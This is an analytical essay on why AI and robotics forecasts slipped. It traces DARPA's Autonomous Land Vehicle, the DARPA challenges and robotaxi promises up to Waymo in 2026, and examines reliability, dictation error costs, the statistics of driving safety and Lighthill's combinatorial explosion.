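The vehicle programme met its early milestones on time or about a year late, although they were ambitious. Clinton Kelly, who ran the programme, asked vision researchers what they could achieve by when, then added about 20% to what they said. They objected strongly, and he settled for a schedule they still thought was too hard.

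The off-road results were also better than they look, because a person in a pickup truck drove the same course at only 10 km/h. But the engineers had picked routes without obstacles less than about 60 to 90 cm high, which the sensors couldn't detect. Ditches remained a major problem, and the vehicle completed only about three-quarters of its runs.

### How the vehicle found the road

For its first demonstration, in May 1985, the ALV had to follow one kilometre of paved road. A colour camera took a picture, and a program used colour to classify each point in it as road or not road. A second program traced the road's edges and calculated a line of points down the middle. A third checked this line against the previous ones and, if it looked wrong, substituted an estimate from stored data. The last program compared the vehicle's position with the line and controlled the steering and brakes.

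The vehicle covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, about 3.5 km/h. It steered by vision for 870 metres, and the rules allowed it to drive without vision for up to a quarter of the distance. It produced 238 descriptions of the road, one every four and a half seconds, and moved about four metres between them. At the scout's 60 km/h, it would have travelled 74 metres between descriptions.

A program can tell road from dirt by colour as long as the colours stay the same. Suppose the camera records asphalt as 110 red and 120 blue, and the dirt beside it as 150 red and 100 blue. The program can then treat every point with more blue than red as road. But sunlight is redder late in the day. If this raises all the red values by a fifth, the asphalt measures 132 red and 120 blue, and the program classifies the whole road as dirt. The ALV used a more elaborate method, but engineers still had to adjust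 it by hand for each road and each kind of weather.

The program's performance changed from month to month and sometimes from one test to the next. It could tell the pavement from the dirt shoulder until heavy vehicles carried dirt onto the pavement. In autumn the low sun glittered on polished pebbles in the tarmac. The eight-ton vehicle and the Colorado winters damaged the road, and the patches of new asphalt were a different colour from the old.

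Shadows caused trouble because many programs looked for edges, and the edge of a shadow is often much sharper than the edge of a road. Researchers had known this since the 1970s. At Stanford, Hans Moravec's robot cart took about ten minutes to move one metre, and outdoors it lost its way after about 15 metres, usually because of shadows. At Carnegie Mellon, researchers tested a smaller vehicle in a park, where the program sometimes mistook tree trunks for roads. Black-and-white cameras could barely separate the grey path from its surroundings, so the researchers marked it with masking tape.

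Researchers struggled to write a program that could handle both hills and bends. One from the University of Maryland worked in the laboratory but calculated that some real roads folded back underneath themselves. Its replacement assumed the ground was perfectly flat. A third handled hills but failed on curves, and a fourth handled both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. In 1991 the Carnegie Mellon researchers still thought no single program could cope with every kind of road.

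### What the demonstrations did to the research

DARPA had intended the ALV to spur vision research. Researchers would develop new methods, and Martin Marietta would test them on the vehicle. But Martin received its contract in August 1984, while DARPA did not sign up most of the researchers until 1985 or later. The agency then added the May 1985 demonstration, six months before the first one it had planned, perhaps to have something to show at congressional budget hearings.

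Martin's engineers therefore bought parts that already worked, and wrote software to pass the next demonstration. One contractor's program for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, so the company could not test it in a car park. In the two months before the June 1986 demonstration, the engineers ran more than 400 tests, which left little time for anyone else's experiments. The universities also could not easily send their programs to Denver, because Martin's computers used a different operating system.

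Chuck Thorpe of Carnegie Mellon worried that the engineering and demonstrations were taking over from the science. With DARPA's support, his group converted a Chevrolet van into a laboratory called Navlab, which could carry computers and researchers and drive as slowly as an experiment required. By November 1986 the van was following a park road.

The demonstrations had some value because they exposed problems that had not shown up in the laboratory, such as the dirt and the glittering pebbles. By 1987 the vehicle was also using software from the universities and from Hughes, an electronics company, whose program planned the first cross-country drives. In November the ALV averaged 14 km/h in a demonstration that required 10 km/h. A panel visited the next day, and one of its members, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon, called the programme "too much demo-driven". DARPA quietly abandoned the milestones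 and cancelled the project the following April. The army had shown little interest, and one officer complained that the vehicle was an easy target because it was huge, slow and painted white.

### Fast driving on easy roads

Other vehicles soon reached the speeds that the ALV had missed. In the late 1980s, a vehicle from Ernst Dickmanns's team at the Bundeswehr University in Munich drove itself at about 100 km/h on a German motorway. Its vision system analysed only the small patches of each image where it predicted the road's edges and markings would be. Shadows, puddles and dirt could cause errors, and the system did not detect obstacles.

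In 1991 a Carnegie Mellon system called ALVINN drove at over 80 km/h. Its designer, Dean Pomerleau, trained a small neural network on camera images paired with a human driver's steering, so it learned for itself which features of the road mattered. This greatly reduced the hand adjustment that had slowed the ALV. In 1995 another Carnegie Mellon program steered a car for 98% of the distance from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while the researchers worked the accelerator and brake.

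If ALVINN counts, DARPA's target of 80 km/h by 1990 was met only a year late, in eight years instead of seven, a slip ratio of about 1.1. But speed was a poor measure of progress, because a car on a motorway can do well by staying between two lines. The remaining work was dealing with anything else that might be in the lane, and the plan set no numerical target for that.

Some engineers recognized how much work remained. *Achieving Intelligent Performance in Autonomous Driving*, a report written after the army's Demo III vehicle trials, estimated that intelligent driving on roads would need new sensors and another fifteen years of work at the same level of effort. The trials ended around 2001, so the estimate pointed to the late 2010s. That was about right for the first driverless taxis, though companies spent far more money than the report assumed.

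### The DARPA challenges

In 2000 Congress set a goal that a third of the US forces' ground combat vehicles should run without people on board by 2015. The forces came nowhere near this by the deadline and still had not met the goal in 2026, which gives a slip ratio of at least 1.7 (26 years against a planned 15). To speed up development, DARPA offered prizes for vehicles that could finish a course with nobody inside or steering remotely.

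| Year | Course | Starters | Finishers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | about 230 km of desert | 15 | 0 | Carnegie Mellon, about 12 km |
| 2005 | 212 km of desert | 23 | 5 | Stanford, 6 hours 54 minutes |
| 2007 | about 96 km of closed streets | 11 | 6 | Carnegie Mellon, about 4 hours 10 minutes |

In the first race, in 2004, the best vehicle got stuck after 5% of the course. Nineteen months later, in the 2005 race, all but one of the vehicles that started went further.

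Stanford's winning car, Stanley, dealt with the ALV's colour problem by updating its definition of road colours as it drove. Laser scanners measured the shape of the ground up to about 25 metres ahead and found the flat part. The program then used the colours of that patch in the camera image to pick out road well beyond the lasers' range. When the light or the surface changed, the lasers supplied new examples and the program updated its definition without any adjustment by an engineer.

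The desert races nevertheless left out most of what makes driving difficult. Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a file with thousands of GPS points that marked the route, its width and its speed limits, so the vehicles did not have to choose a route. They met no oncoming traffic or pedestrians, and DARPA officials stopped vehicles by radio to keep them apart.

The 2007 race took place on a disused air base in California. The vehicles had to obey traffic rules, park, merge and take turns at junctions while sharing the roads with each other and several dozen cars driven by professionals. Two of the robots, from MIT and Cornell, collided at low speed. The winner averaged about 23 km/h. The setting was much more varied than the factories of the 1980s, but it was still controlled. DARPA had again supplied a map, which included the stop signs, and there were no pedestrians, cyclists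 or traffic lights.

The army has only recently had something close to the scout planned in 1983. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes an exercise in November 2025 in which soldiers sent driverless off-road vehicles on long-range reconnaissance. The vehicles do not need satellite positioning or pre-mapped routes. DARPA gave no speeds or distances, so treating the exercise as a match for the 1983 plan is generous. If it counts, the scout took 42 years instead of 10, a slip ratio of 4.2.

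### What the companies promised

Google hired several of the challenge engineers and in 2009 started a driverless car project, which became the company Waymo in 2016. Carmakers, taxi app companies and suppliers followed, and by 2017 many of them had announced dates for driverless vehicles. The ratios in the table are calculated up to 2026.

| Promise | Made | Date promised | Outcome | Slip ratio |
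|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan: several self-driving models on sale | 2013 | 2020 | cars that steer on motorways while the driver watches the road | at least 1.9 |
| BMW: a fully automated car in production | 2016 | 2021 | a new electric model with driver assistance | at least 2 |
| Ford: taxis without steering wheels or pedals, built in large numbers | 2016 | 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their self-driving venture in 2022 | at least 2 |
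| Lyft: most of its rides in self-driving cars | 2016 | 2021 | sold its self-driving division in 2021 | at least 2 |
| General Motors: driverless taxis on a large scale in big cities | 2017 | 2019 | a small service in San Francisco from 2022, closed in 2024 | at least 4.5 |
| Waymo: enough cars for a million trips a day | 2018 | 2022 | about 70,000 trips a day in November 2026 | at least 2 |
| Tesla: more than a million driverless taxis | 2019 | 2020 | about 30 cars in Austin in 2025, each with an employee on board | at least 7 |

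The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept a list of 20 predictions about driverless vehicles that executives and others had made by 2017. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reports that 18 of them were due by the end of 2025. None of the 18 came true on time, and he counts none as having come true since. His standard is strict, as he does not count a car as driverless if people help it remotely, but most of the predictions also fail a looser one.

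General Motors came closer than most through its subsidiary Cruise, the first company to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major American city. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and the company was slow to give the full facts. Cruise stopped its driverless rides within weeks, and GM closed the taxi business in December 2024. Cruise had also admitted that remote staff were helping its cars a few percent of the time.

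### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo opened rides with nobody in the front seats to the public in October 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix. By the end of 2025 it was also operating in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and planned to add five more cities in 2026. It now gives more than half a million rides a week. The service is a full commercial product, but it is a long way from wide use. Uber alone handled over 250 million trips a week worldwide in late 2025.

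Waymo's best argument for its cars is their safety record. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the miles were mostly on city streets in places with mild weather. Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so comparing them takes far more miles.

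Driverless cars have done less well on freeways. Waymo took its cars off them in May 2026 after several safety incidents, and later put them back. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because several had driven into a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, but it paused driverless freeway rides across the country. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, and Carscoops reported that one had no fix yet.

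This order of events is odd given the history. Driverless cars first drove fast on motorways, in the 1980s, because motorways have clear markings and no pedestrians. The November incidents involved the rare times when those conditions don't hold. Mistakes on motorways are also more dangerous, because a car at 100 km/h has roughly four times the kinetic energy it has at 50 km/h.

Waymo has two American rivals, both well behind. Zoox, which Amazon owns, runs a vehicle without a steering wheel in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. In the summer of 2026, Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that Zoox's service area in San Francisco had grown but was still much smaller than Waymo's, and that the service was still not really open to the public. Tesla started its taxi service in Austin in 2025. That October, Musk said Tesla would have 500 cars in the city by the end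 of the year, but a month later he spoke only of doubling the fleet to about 60. At the time of Brooks's update, Tesla's taxis still had an employee inside or in a car following behind.

### The people who help the cars

Waymo's cars have no driver, but several groups of people keep them running. Customer agents answer passengers' calls. When a car requests help, remote staff look at its images and tell it, for example, that it may ignore a dead traffic light. Gig workers earn around $20 to close a door that a passenger left open.

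A power cut that put out traffic lights across San Francisco on 20 December 2025 made clearer how much the cars depend on human help. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked at once that the staff could not keep up, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo suspended the service and said it would change the software so that the cars could act more decisively in a power cut.

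Brooks also described watching an empty Waymo try to squeeze past a delivery truck on the steep street where he lives. The truck was unloading a nine-foot load that stuck out beyond its side. Brooks walked toward the car three times to make it back up, because he thought it might injure the truck's driver. It eventually turned round and left, probably after a remote worker told it to. Most people would have seen that the truck would be there for a while and taken another street. The Waymo had no difficulty with the road, where the shadows on the hill would have defeated an ALV-style system, but it did not recognize what the people there were doing.

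### Has anyone kept the promise?

Brooks argues that nobody has yet built the self-driving car that companies forecast. They meant a car that needed no further human input once it had its destination, and many people imagined owning one. Now the phrase usually means a taxi service in selected cities. On the standard scale of driving automation, a level 4 car drives itself within a limited area or in limited conditions, and a level 5 car does so everywhere. Nobody claims to have reached level 5, and Brooks thinks Waymo falls somewhat short of level 4 because its cars call on people when they get stuck. These remote staff also cost money, and removing the cost of the driver was much of the reason for building driverless taxis.

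On the other side of the argument, passengers do get into empty cars and reach their destinations. SAE International, the engineering society that publishes the scale, distinguishes remote driving, in which a distant person steers and brakes, from remote assistance, in which that person gives a stuck car information or advice. A level 4 car may use assistance. Waymo says its staff only advise and the car does the driving. The power cut partly supports this, because so few staff could hardly have steered the fleet through 7,000 dark junctions. But it also shows that the service still needs them.

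In 2018 Brooks himself predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". He avoids calling his forecast wrong because the service uses remote staff and the cars still choose some of the stopping places. That is a narrow reading, and few of the executives on his list would be allowed to defend their own forecasts that way.

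Much of the disagreement goes away if the promises are scored separately. Someone who predicted in 2016 that a company would be offering driverless taxi rides somewhere in America by 2021 was right, because Waymo ran a small service near Phoenix. Ford, Lyft and General Motors were wrong, because they promised to offer such rides themselves and in large numbers. At the start of 2026, a private car that could take its sleeping owner anywhere in any weather was still not on sale, and Brooks thought most people had stopped expecting one.

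## Why did working demonstrations not become working products?

In January 1954 an IBM computer in New York translated several dozen Russian sentences into English in front of reporters. The program used 250 words and six rules of grammar. Léon Dostert of Georgetown University, who led the project, suggested that machines might translate in important fields within five years, perhaps three. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had organised a conference on machine translation at MIT two years earlier, thought the demonstration had proved nothing to experts. In *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962), he warned newspaper readers to expect more like it, and said that anyone who took them for another Sputnik would be "badly deceived".

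Bar-Hillel supported the warning with a rough calculation. A good human translator needed up to two hours for a page of a Russian scientific article and charged about £2. A computer would take a minute and cost about the same. If 100 scientists each spent six minutes reading the human translation, they would use ten hours, worth about £10. The computer's clumsy English would take them at least twice as long to read and cost £20 of their time. The computer would therefore save two hours of a translator's work but waste ten hours of the readers' time. Bar-Hillel added that a computer six times as fast and half as expensive would make little difference, because most of the cost came from the poor quality of the text.

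Speech recognition, machine vision and robotics had the same problem. Harpy, MIT's block-copying system and the Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) all worked in demonstrations, but none was useful to ordinary customers.

### The first-step fallacy

Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, credits Bar-Hillel with naming the mistake behind many of the forecasts, the "first step fallacy". Calling an early success a first step assumes that there is a last step and that more work of the same kind will lead to it. Dreyfus compared this to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky, since the climber's steady gain in height is no evidence that the climb will get there.

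Some researchers noticed the problem themselves. Danny Hillis arrived at MIT as a student in 1974, when its AI laboratory was growing very quickly, and wondered whether general intelligence might be close. Muehlhauser quotes his recollection that a few years later "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that", and the new methods did not seem to work on larger problems.

The argument gives no way of telling which early successes will lead to working systems. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked Dreyfus for supposedly arguing that an arm controlled by a digital computer could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. By the late 1980s Russell Andersson of Bell Laboratories had built a robot that played it, and in 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of 29 matches against people. Bar-Hillel also went too far. He called fully automatic translation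 "wholly utopian" because he thought a computer could never have the background knowledge to work out whether "slow neutrons and protons" means that the protons are slow too. Language models now routinely handle such ambiguities. Dreyfus's 2012 claim that there was no reason to think AI was even possible now looks even weaker.

Both men were right about the methods they criticised. Adding words and rules to the 1954 program never produced a modern translator. Engineers also replaced Harpy's compiled grammar, the labelling of corners and the ALV's hand-adjusted colours with programs that learned from examples. The fallacy is therefore a good reason to doubt that a particular method will reach the goal by a particular date, but it gives little reason to think that no method ever will.

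Some early demonstrations did lead to later advances. The network that Yann LeCun's group trained to read digits in 1989 is a direct ancestor of the one that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. In 1989 it looked no more impressive than many programs that produced no further progress.

### What the demonstrations held fixed

Every demonstration simplifies something, often harmlessly. The table shows what the builders held fixed in six cases and what happened when those conditions changed.

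| Demonstration | Held fixed | Outside those conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy, speech, 1976 | sentences that fitted a small grammar | dictation products of about 1990 allowed free wording but needed a pause after every word |
| Microsoft's parity result, speech, 2017 | a separate recording of each caller, assigned topics | good systems still made about ten errors per hundred words in business meetings in 2025 |
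| Block copying at MIT, vision, 1970 | plain solids on a bare surface | shadows, wood grain and printing produced false edges |
| Pneumonia networks, vision, 2018 | X-rays from hospitals that had supplied training examples | accuracy fell at a hospital that had supplied none |
| Welding robots, early 1980s | every part in the same position | the robot welded the wrong place |
| ALV, driving, 1985 | one kilometre of familiar road | dirt, low sun and new asphalt misled the program |

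Harpy's small vocabulary and small grammar both made the task look easier, but tests of similar systems with larger vocabularies or freer grammars showed that only the grammar hid much of the difficulty. A funder could have learned a lot by asking the builders to relax one condition at a time and report how fast the errors rose. Trying a network that reads X-rays at a new hospital is the same kind of test.

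A company can also limit a product to a controlled setting. Many factory vision systems used template matching, which could reject good parts when a part's size, appearance or orientation varied, according to the trade magazine Machine Design. Factories therefore had to hold each part in a fixture and control the light. Waymo similarly started its self-driving cars in suburbs with wide streets and dry weather.

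Developers could control the setting in factories and partly on roads, but hardly at all in speech recognition. A dictation company could ask its customers to do little more than wear a headset, and it couldn't choose their words. Settings therefore explain much of the delay in dictation and household robots. They explain less of the delay in American factories, because Japanese factories installed far more robots with the same limitations.

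### Long tasks and fast production lines

Suppose a household robot needs 100 movements to clear the table and load the dishwasher, and gets each one right 99% of the time. If any failure spoils the job and the failures are independent, the robot has about a 37% chance of finishing (0.99^100), so it would fail on most evenings. But a company filming a demonstration needs only one success, and has about a 75% chance of getting one in three attempts. To finish the job on 99 evenings out of 100, the robot could fail only once in about 10,000 movements, instead of once in 100.

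This calculation underestimates how often a robot will succeed if it can recover from its mistakes. If it notices nine out of ten of its failures and tries again, its chance of finishing the job rises from 37% to about 90%, the same as if it failed one-tenth as often. Makers of household robots may therefore gain more from teaching a robot to notice mistakes than from making its grip more accurate. This may not hold for mistakes that do damage, such as breaking a glass.

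In the slides *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, Brooks (2025) gave the rule that a robot technology needs at least ten years after a laboratory demonstration to become cheap and work 99.9% of the time. Each further nine, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, takes about ten more years.

He based the rule on experience, and the slides contain no data for it. Test scores can improve faster. The winning error rate on ImageNet, for example, fell from about 26% to under 4% in four years, but those programs only had to label photographs. A robot's reliability also depends on its motors, its grippers and the objects customers leave on the floor. Engineers have to find many of the failures one at a time.

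Factories need high reliability because they repeat the same short task so often. Some production lines had reached 1,000 parts a minute by 1990. At that speed, a machine that judges 99.9% of parts correctly makes one mistake a minute, or 480 in an eight-hour shift.

How much this matters depends on how many parts are faulty. If one in 1,000 is, the machine catches nearly all of the faulty parts but also rejects about one good part for each, so about half of the rejected parts are good. Modern mass production can do much better. Drury and colleagues mention rates of one in a million in *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*. At that rate, the same machine would reject about 1,000 good parts for every faulty one. This may be acceptable for cheap parts such as razor blades, but if each part costs $50, the factory either throws away $24,000 of good parts every shift or pays somebody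 to check the rejects.

According to See and colleagues, human inspectors typically get 20 to 30% of judgements wrong, and even on very simple tasks the best achieve about one error in 1,000. A machine that was 99.9% accurate would have matched the best inspectors, but the machines of the 1980s often fell well short of that. In 1983 Colin Drury and a colleague tested an automatic system on roller bearings for jet engines and found that neither the inspectors nor the machine did the job well alone. Later experiments found that people and machines working together usually did best, which meant the factory had to pay for both.

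### When does dictation beat typing?

*Continuous Speech Recognition for Clinicians* (Zafar, Overhage and McDonald, 1999) reported claims that dictation products recognised more than 95% of words at 150 words a minute. At 95% accuracy, a 1,000-word letter contains about 50 errors, which the writer has to find and fix.

Larson and Mowatt (2003), in *Speech Error Correction*, summarised an experiment from 1999 in which people copied out text by keyboard and with the three leading dictation products. Its results give these times for a 1,000-word letter, including corrections:

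| Method | Corrected words per minute | Time for 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | 32.5 | 31 minutes |
| Dictation, new user | 13.6 | 74 minutes |
| Dictation, after weeks of practice | 25.1 | 40 minutes |

Speaking the letter takes only about ten minutes at the 102 words a minute that Larson and Mowatt measured. The practised user therefore spends about 30 minutes on corrections, or an average of 36 seconds each if there are 50.

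Corrections were slow because they often went wrong. The user had to select the word by voice or mouse and then say it again, and repeating it worked only 47% of the time. Sometimes the program typed the command "select" into the text. About a third of all corrections repaired damage from an earlier correction. In Larson and Mowatt's experiment, people who had to select words by voice needed an average of 17 minutes to fix a paragraph of about 90 words. This was a severe test, with twelve beginners and a deliberately poor microphone. But *VoiceAlign* (2026) cites another early study in which users spent 66% of their time correcting errors, and notes that researchers have done little work on the correction tools in current products.

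If each correction takes 36 seconds, dictating the letter takes as long as typing it when there are about 35 errors, an accuracy of 96.5%. At 99% the letter has ten errors and takes 16 minutes, about half the typing time. A few percentage points of accuracy therefore determine whether dictation wastes the user's time or saves a lot of it. In a demonstration the two products would look almost the same, because the audience watches words appear and does not have to correct them.

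Whether dictation is faster than typing also depends on the user. A skilled typist would beat dictation even if it were 97 or 98% accurate. The reviewer in Route Fifty's *Speech systems reduce the need for keyboards* (2001) expected dictation to suit older people who had never learned to type, but found that they were usually faster typing with one finger, because they had to type the corrections anyway. He thought the software was practical for someone with a severe disability, who could reach 20 words a minute with practice.

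By 2016, speech recognition had improved, and on phones it was competing with small glass keyboards, which were much slower to type on than full-size ones. *Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text Entry for Short Messages in Two Languages* (2016) found that speech was about three times as fast as typing on a phone. Perfect transcription would have made people dictating in English only 17% faster still.

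Errors may now matter less for a different reason. When somebody dictates a request to an AI agent, the language model reading it can often tell what the person meant. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) found that people's typing errors had little effect on reasoning models, and advised the makers of dictation tools to change as little as possible in what the user had said. The study imitated speech by having a model rewrite text instead of using real recordings, so it did not test the errors a recogniser makes. If the finding holds for those errors, people dictating to an agent need to make fewer of the 50 corrections, though someone dictating a letter to a client still has to make them all.

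### Proving that a car is safe

Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and in 2013 about 1.09 people died for every 100 million of them. A driverless car that kills someone every 50 million miles would be twice as deadly as human drivers, yet a company could test it for years without noticing. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were no deadlier than people:

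n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet is safer than human drivers would take 275 million miles without a death. Human drivers have a 99.9999989% chance of completing any one mile without a death. A fleet exactly as deadly would have only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without killing anyone, so a fleet that manages it is probably safer.

A hundred self-driving cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to show that they were probably no worse than human drivers. In 2016 Ford and BMW were promising fully automated cars by 2021, but a company that began such a test in 2016 would have finished around 2028. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. They concluded that nobody could prove a car's safety by test-driving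 it before release.

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same formula requires only about 4 million miles for them. Waymo had driven more than 270 million driverless miles by June 2026, so it can make a strong case that its cars cause fewer injuries, but whether they cause fewer deaths is still an open question. The figure of 275 million miles for deaths also applies only if nobody has died. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit several vehicles stopped at a light, including an empty Waymo, and killed one person. The national death rate includes such crashes regardless of who caused them, so this death counts, and with one death the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

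Other engineers have criticised the details. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) argued that RAND, Volvo and the supplier Mobileye had all used a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few deaths, and proposed a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. On a safety engineers' mailing list, Ladkin (2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*) complained that Kalra and Paddock had not mentioned similar aerospace work from almost 25 years earlier. Phil Koopman, another engineer on the list, called their report dated because researchers had since explored the limits of the calculation. One limit is that companies keep changing their software, and miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

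This arithmetic means that the companies promising safe cars for 2021 had no practical way of knowing by then whether they had built them. American regulators did not require them to drive 275 million miles before launching, but the cautious ones started small and gathered the miles by carrying passengers, which was slow.

Some products can tolerate far more mistakes than others, which partly explains which ones arrived first. A robot vacuum cleaner can miss a patch and a video caption can contain a wrong word. Companies sold both long before they offered rides in driverless cars.

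### Fitting the machine to the customer

Computing became hundreds of times cheaper between 1984 and 2003, but the price of a factory vision system fell by perhaps a quarter after inflation. A typical system cost $30,000 to $40,000 in 1984, and Quality Magazine's *Seeing Machine Vision in a Different Light* (2003) gave an average of at least $40,000. The later systems could do more, so buyers were getting better value, but much of the money was still going on things other than computing. The article also said that a vision project carried almost no risk, "provided the correct application can be identified". The work of finding that application had ruined many of the vision companies of the 1980s.

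Small production runs made the problem worse. *Programmable Automation Technologies*, a chapter of a 1984 study by the US Office of Technology Assessment, cited an estimate that American factories made 75% of metal parts in batches, too few at a time to justify specialised machinery. The engineer who popularised this figure admitted he had lost track of its source. Suppose it costs $10,000 to build the fixtures and prepare the program for a new part. That adds four cents to each part in a run of 250,000, but $40 to each part in a batch of 250. Robots and vision systems were supposed to suit batches because factories could reprogram them, but factories still had to pay for new fixtures.

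Machines from different makers also did not work together. Some controllers for cutting machines accepted the number two only as "2", while others needed "2.000". Engineers could have agreed on standards, but the committees that wrote them became more cautious after the Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that an organisation could be liable if participants misused its standards against a competitor.

The technology was only part of the problem. According to the same chapter, existing tools were good enough for the great majority of near-term uses, and manufacturers had barely begun to exploit them. Better demonstrations would therefore not have sold many more robots in 1984, because factories had few people who could install the ones already on sale.

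### Rivals that were already there

A new machine has to beat whatever the customer is already using, and the older method usually keeps improving while the replacement is being developed. The keyboard is the clearest case. Office workers already knew how to type, word processors made their mistakes easy to fix, and a keyboard came free with every computer. Dictation software fell below $50 in the 1990s, so price was no longer the obstacle, but dictating a 1,000-word letter still took even a practised user about nine minutes longer than typing it.

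Robots faced strong competition from fixed machinery. A robot of the 1980s moved about as fast as a person, while a machine built to transfer one kind of part was considerably faster and sometimes cheaper. The engineer Warren Seering complained that designers copied people instead of looking for what a robot could do better. People tighten a bolt in half turns because their wrists cannot turn all the way round, and most robots did the same, though a robot's wrist could keep spinning.

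Vision systems also competed with simpler methods. A factory could identify a part arriving at a machine by reading an optical code printed on it, like the ones on groceries, instead of recognising the part's shape. It could avoid shipping faulty goods by measuring the production process and correcting it when the average began to drift, before any faulty parts appeared. Both methods replaced a hard perception problem with an easy measurement problem, which helped customers but shrank the market that forecasters had estimated for vision systems.

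Fear of lawsuits delays machines that replace a careful person, but it can speed up the adoption of machines that check work. When a thousand people drive their own cars, each crash involves one driver and one insurer, but a company that runs a thousand driverless cars has to answer for all of them. Cruise lost its whole business after a single crash and its aftermath. Johnson & Johnson, however, bought its pill-checking machines partly because a mistake could lead to a lawsuit.

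### Brooks's four time scales

In his August 2026 essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that people misjudge these delays because they mix up four processes that run at different speeds.

| Process | Time, according to Brooks | His example |
|---|---|---|
| Research, from an idea to a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes far longer | neural networks, about 60 years from the first models to image recognition and language models |
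| Hype | months to a few years | advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco buses, from none in mid-2025 to almost every AI advertisement a year later |
| Deployment at scale, from a well-engineered product to mass use | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Unix, begun in 1969, whose free relative Linux Microsoft adopted in 2012 |
| Reshaping the economy | more than 50 years of deployment | electricity in homes, air travel, shipping containers |

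Once a laboratory method works, it can improve every six months or so, and Brooks thinks people expect the later stages to move as fast. He heard Ernst Dickmanns talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987, and first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. By 2026 Waymo had permission to run about 4,000 cars in San Francisco, a small fraction of the cars there. The night before he published his essay, one of them dropped him somewhere other than his house, even though he had spent more than 20 minutes talking to customer support.

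His deployment times fit speech recognition well. Dictation products were on sale by 1990, and most people began using speech recognition some time after 2010. His times also fit robots and cars, though his estimate for the household robot is, if anything, too optimistic.

AI chatbots are far ahead of a 20-year schedule. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and four years later more than a billion people use AI. That is not yet wide use in the strict sense, since roughly six billion people are online. Facebook also spread quickly, reaching a billion users in 2012, eight years after it began. When a reader of the essay asked Brooks whether the cycles might be getting shorter, he answered that everyone in his examples had also thought their own time was different. That doesn't settle the question, because he chose the examples and most of them were slow.

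Chatbots spread quickly because they avoided most of the obstacles that held up the older products. They had several advantages that a dictation program in 1997 mostly lacked and a welding robot lacked entirely. People already owned the phones and computers they needed, so nobody had to build or install new equipment. Users could type anything, so companies did not have to fit the product to each customer. Many mistakes caused only brief annoyance, and a person usually read the answer before acting on it. The basic version was also free.

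Brooks's claim about software is more convincing when applied to businesses that have to reorganise their work. He was writing about companies that wait to see how others get on, or do not want to change established practices. Asking a chatbot to improve an email requires no such change. Radiology is closer to what he had in mind, and hospitals there bought hundreds of AI products and also hired more radiologists. Agents that carry out long tasks on their own may spread through offices faster than AI did in radiology, but the calculation about 100 steps applies to them again, because a person no longer checks each step.

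The 50-year figure for reshaping an economy looks too long even for one of his own examples, container shipping, which greatly changed world trade in under 30 years. The first modern container ship sailed from New Jersey in 1956, and by the early 1980s containers carried much of the general cargo between rich countries.

The essay's argument is much stronger for hardware, because each extra unit takes money and time to make. In an afternoon, a company can copy an improved program to every humanoid robot it has sold, but it still has to build the robots. If humanoid shipments doubled every year from about 13,000 in 2025, they would first pass a million a year in 2032. The industrial robot makers of the 1980s never approached that growth rate for long.

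## Would more computing power and data have kept the schedules?

Cost and unreliability kept many working demonstrations from becoming products, but until the 1990s most programs could not handle free speech or ordinary scenes even in a laboratory. Some researchers blamed their methods, and others thought their computers were far too small.

### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In 1972 Britain's main funder of university research, the Science Research Council, asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. In *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, which the council published in 1973, he judged that the money spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted" and that reading handwriting was "completely out of reach". He saw "negligible hope" that robots with cameras and arms would approach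 human skill.

He singled out one general cause, the failure to recognise the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a robot can make ten different moves at each step, and its program looks for a good plan by checking every sequence of moves. If the computer can check 1,000 plans a second, the search takes this long:

| Steps in the plan | Possible plans | Time | Time on a computer 1,000 times as fast |
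|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 million | 17 minutes | 1 second |
| 9 | 1 billion | 12 days | 17 minutes |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 32 years | 12 days |

The faster computer can plan only three more steps in the same time. A robot that needs 100 movements to clear a table could not plan them this way on any computer.

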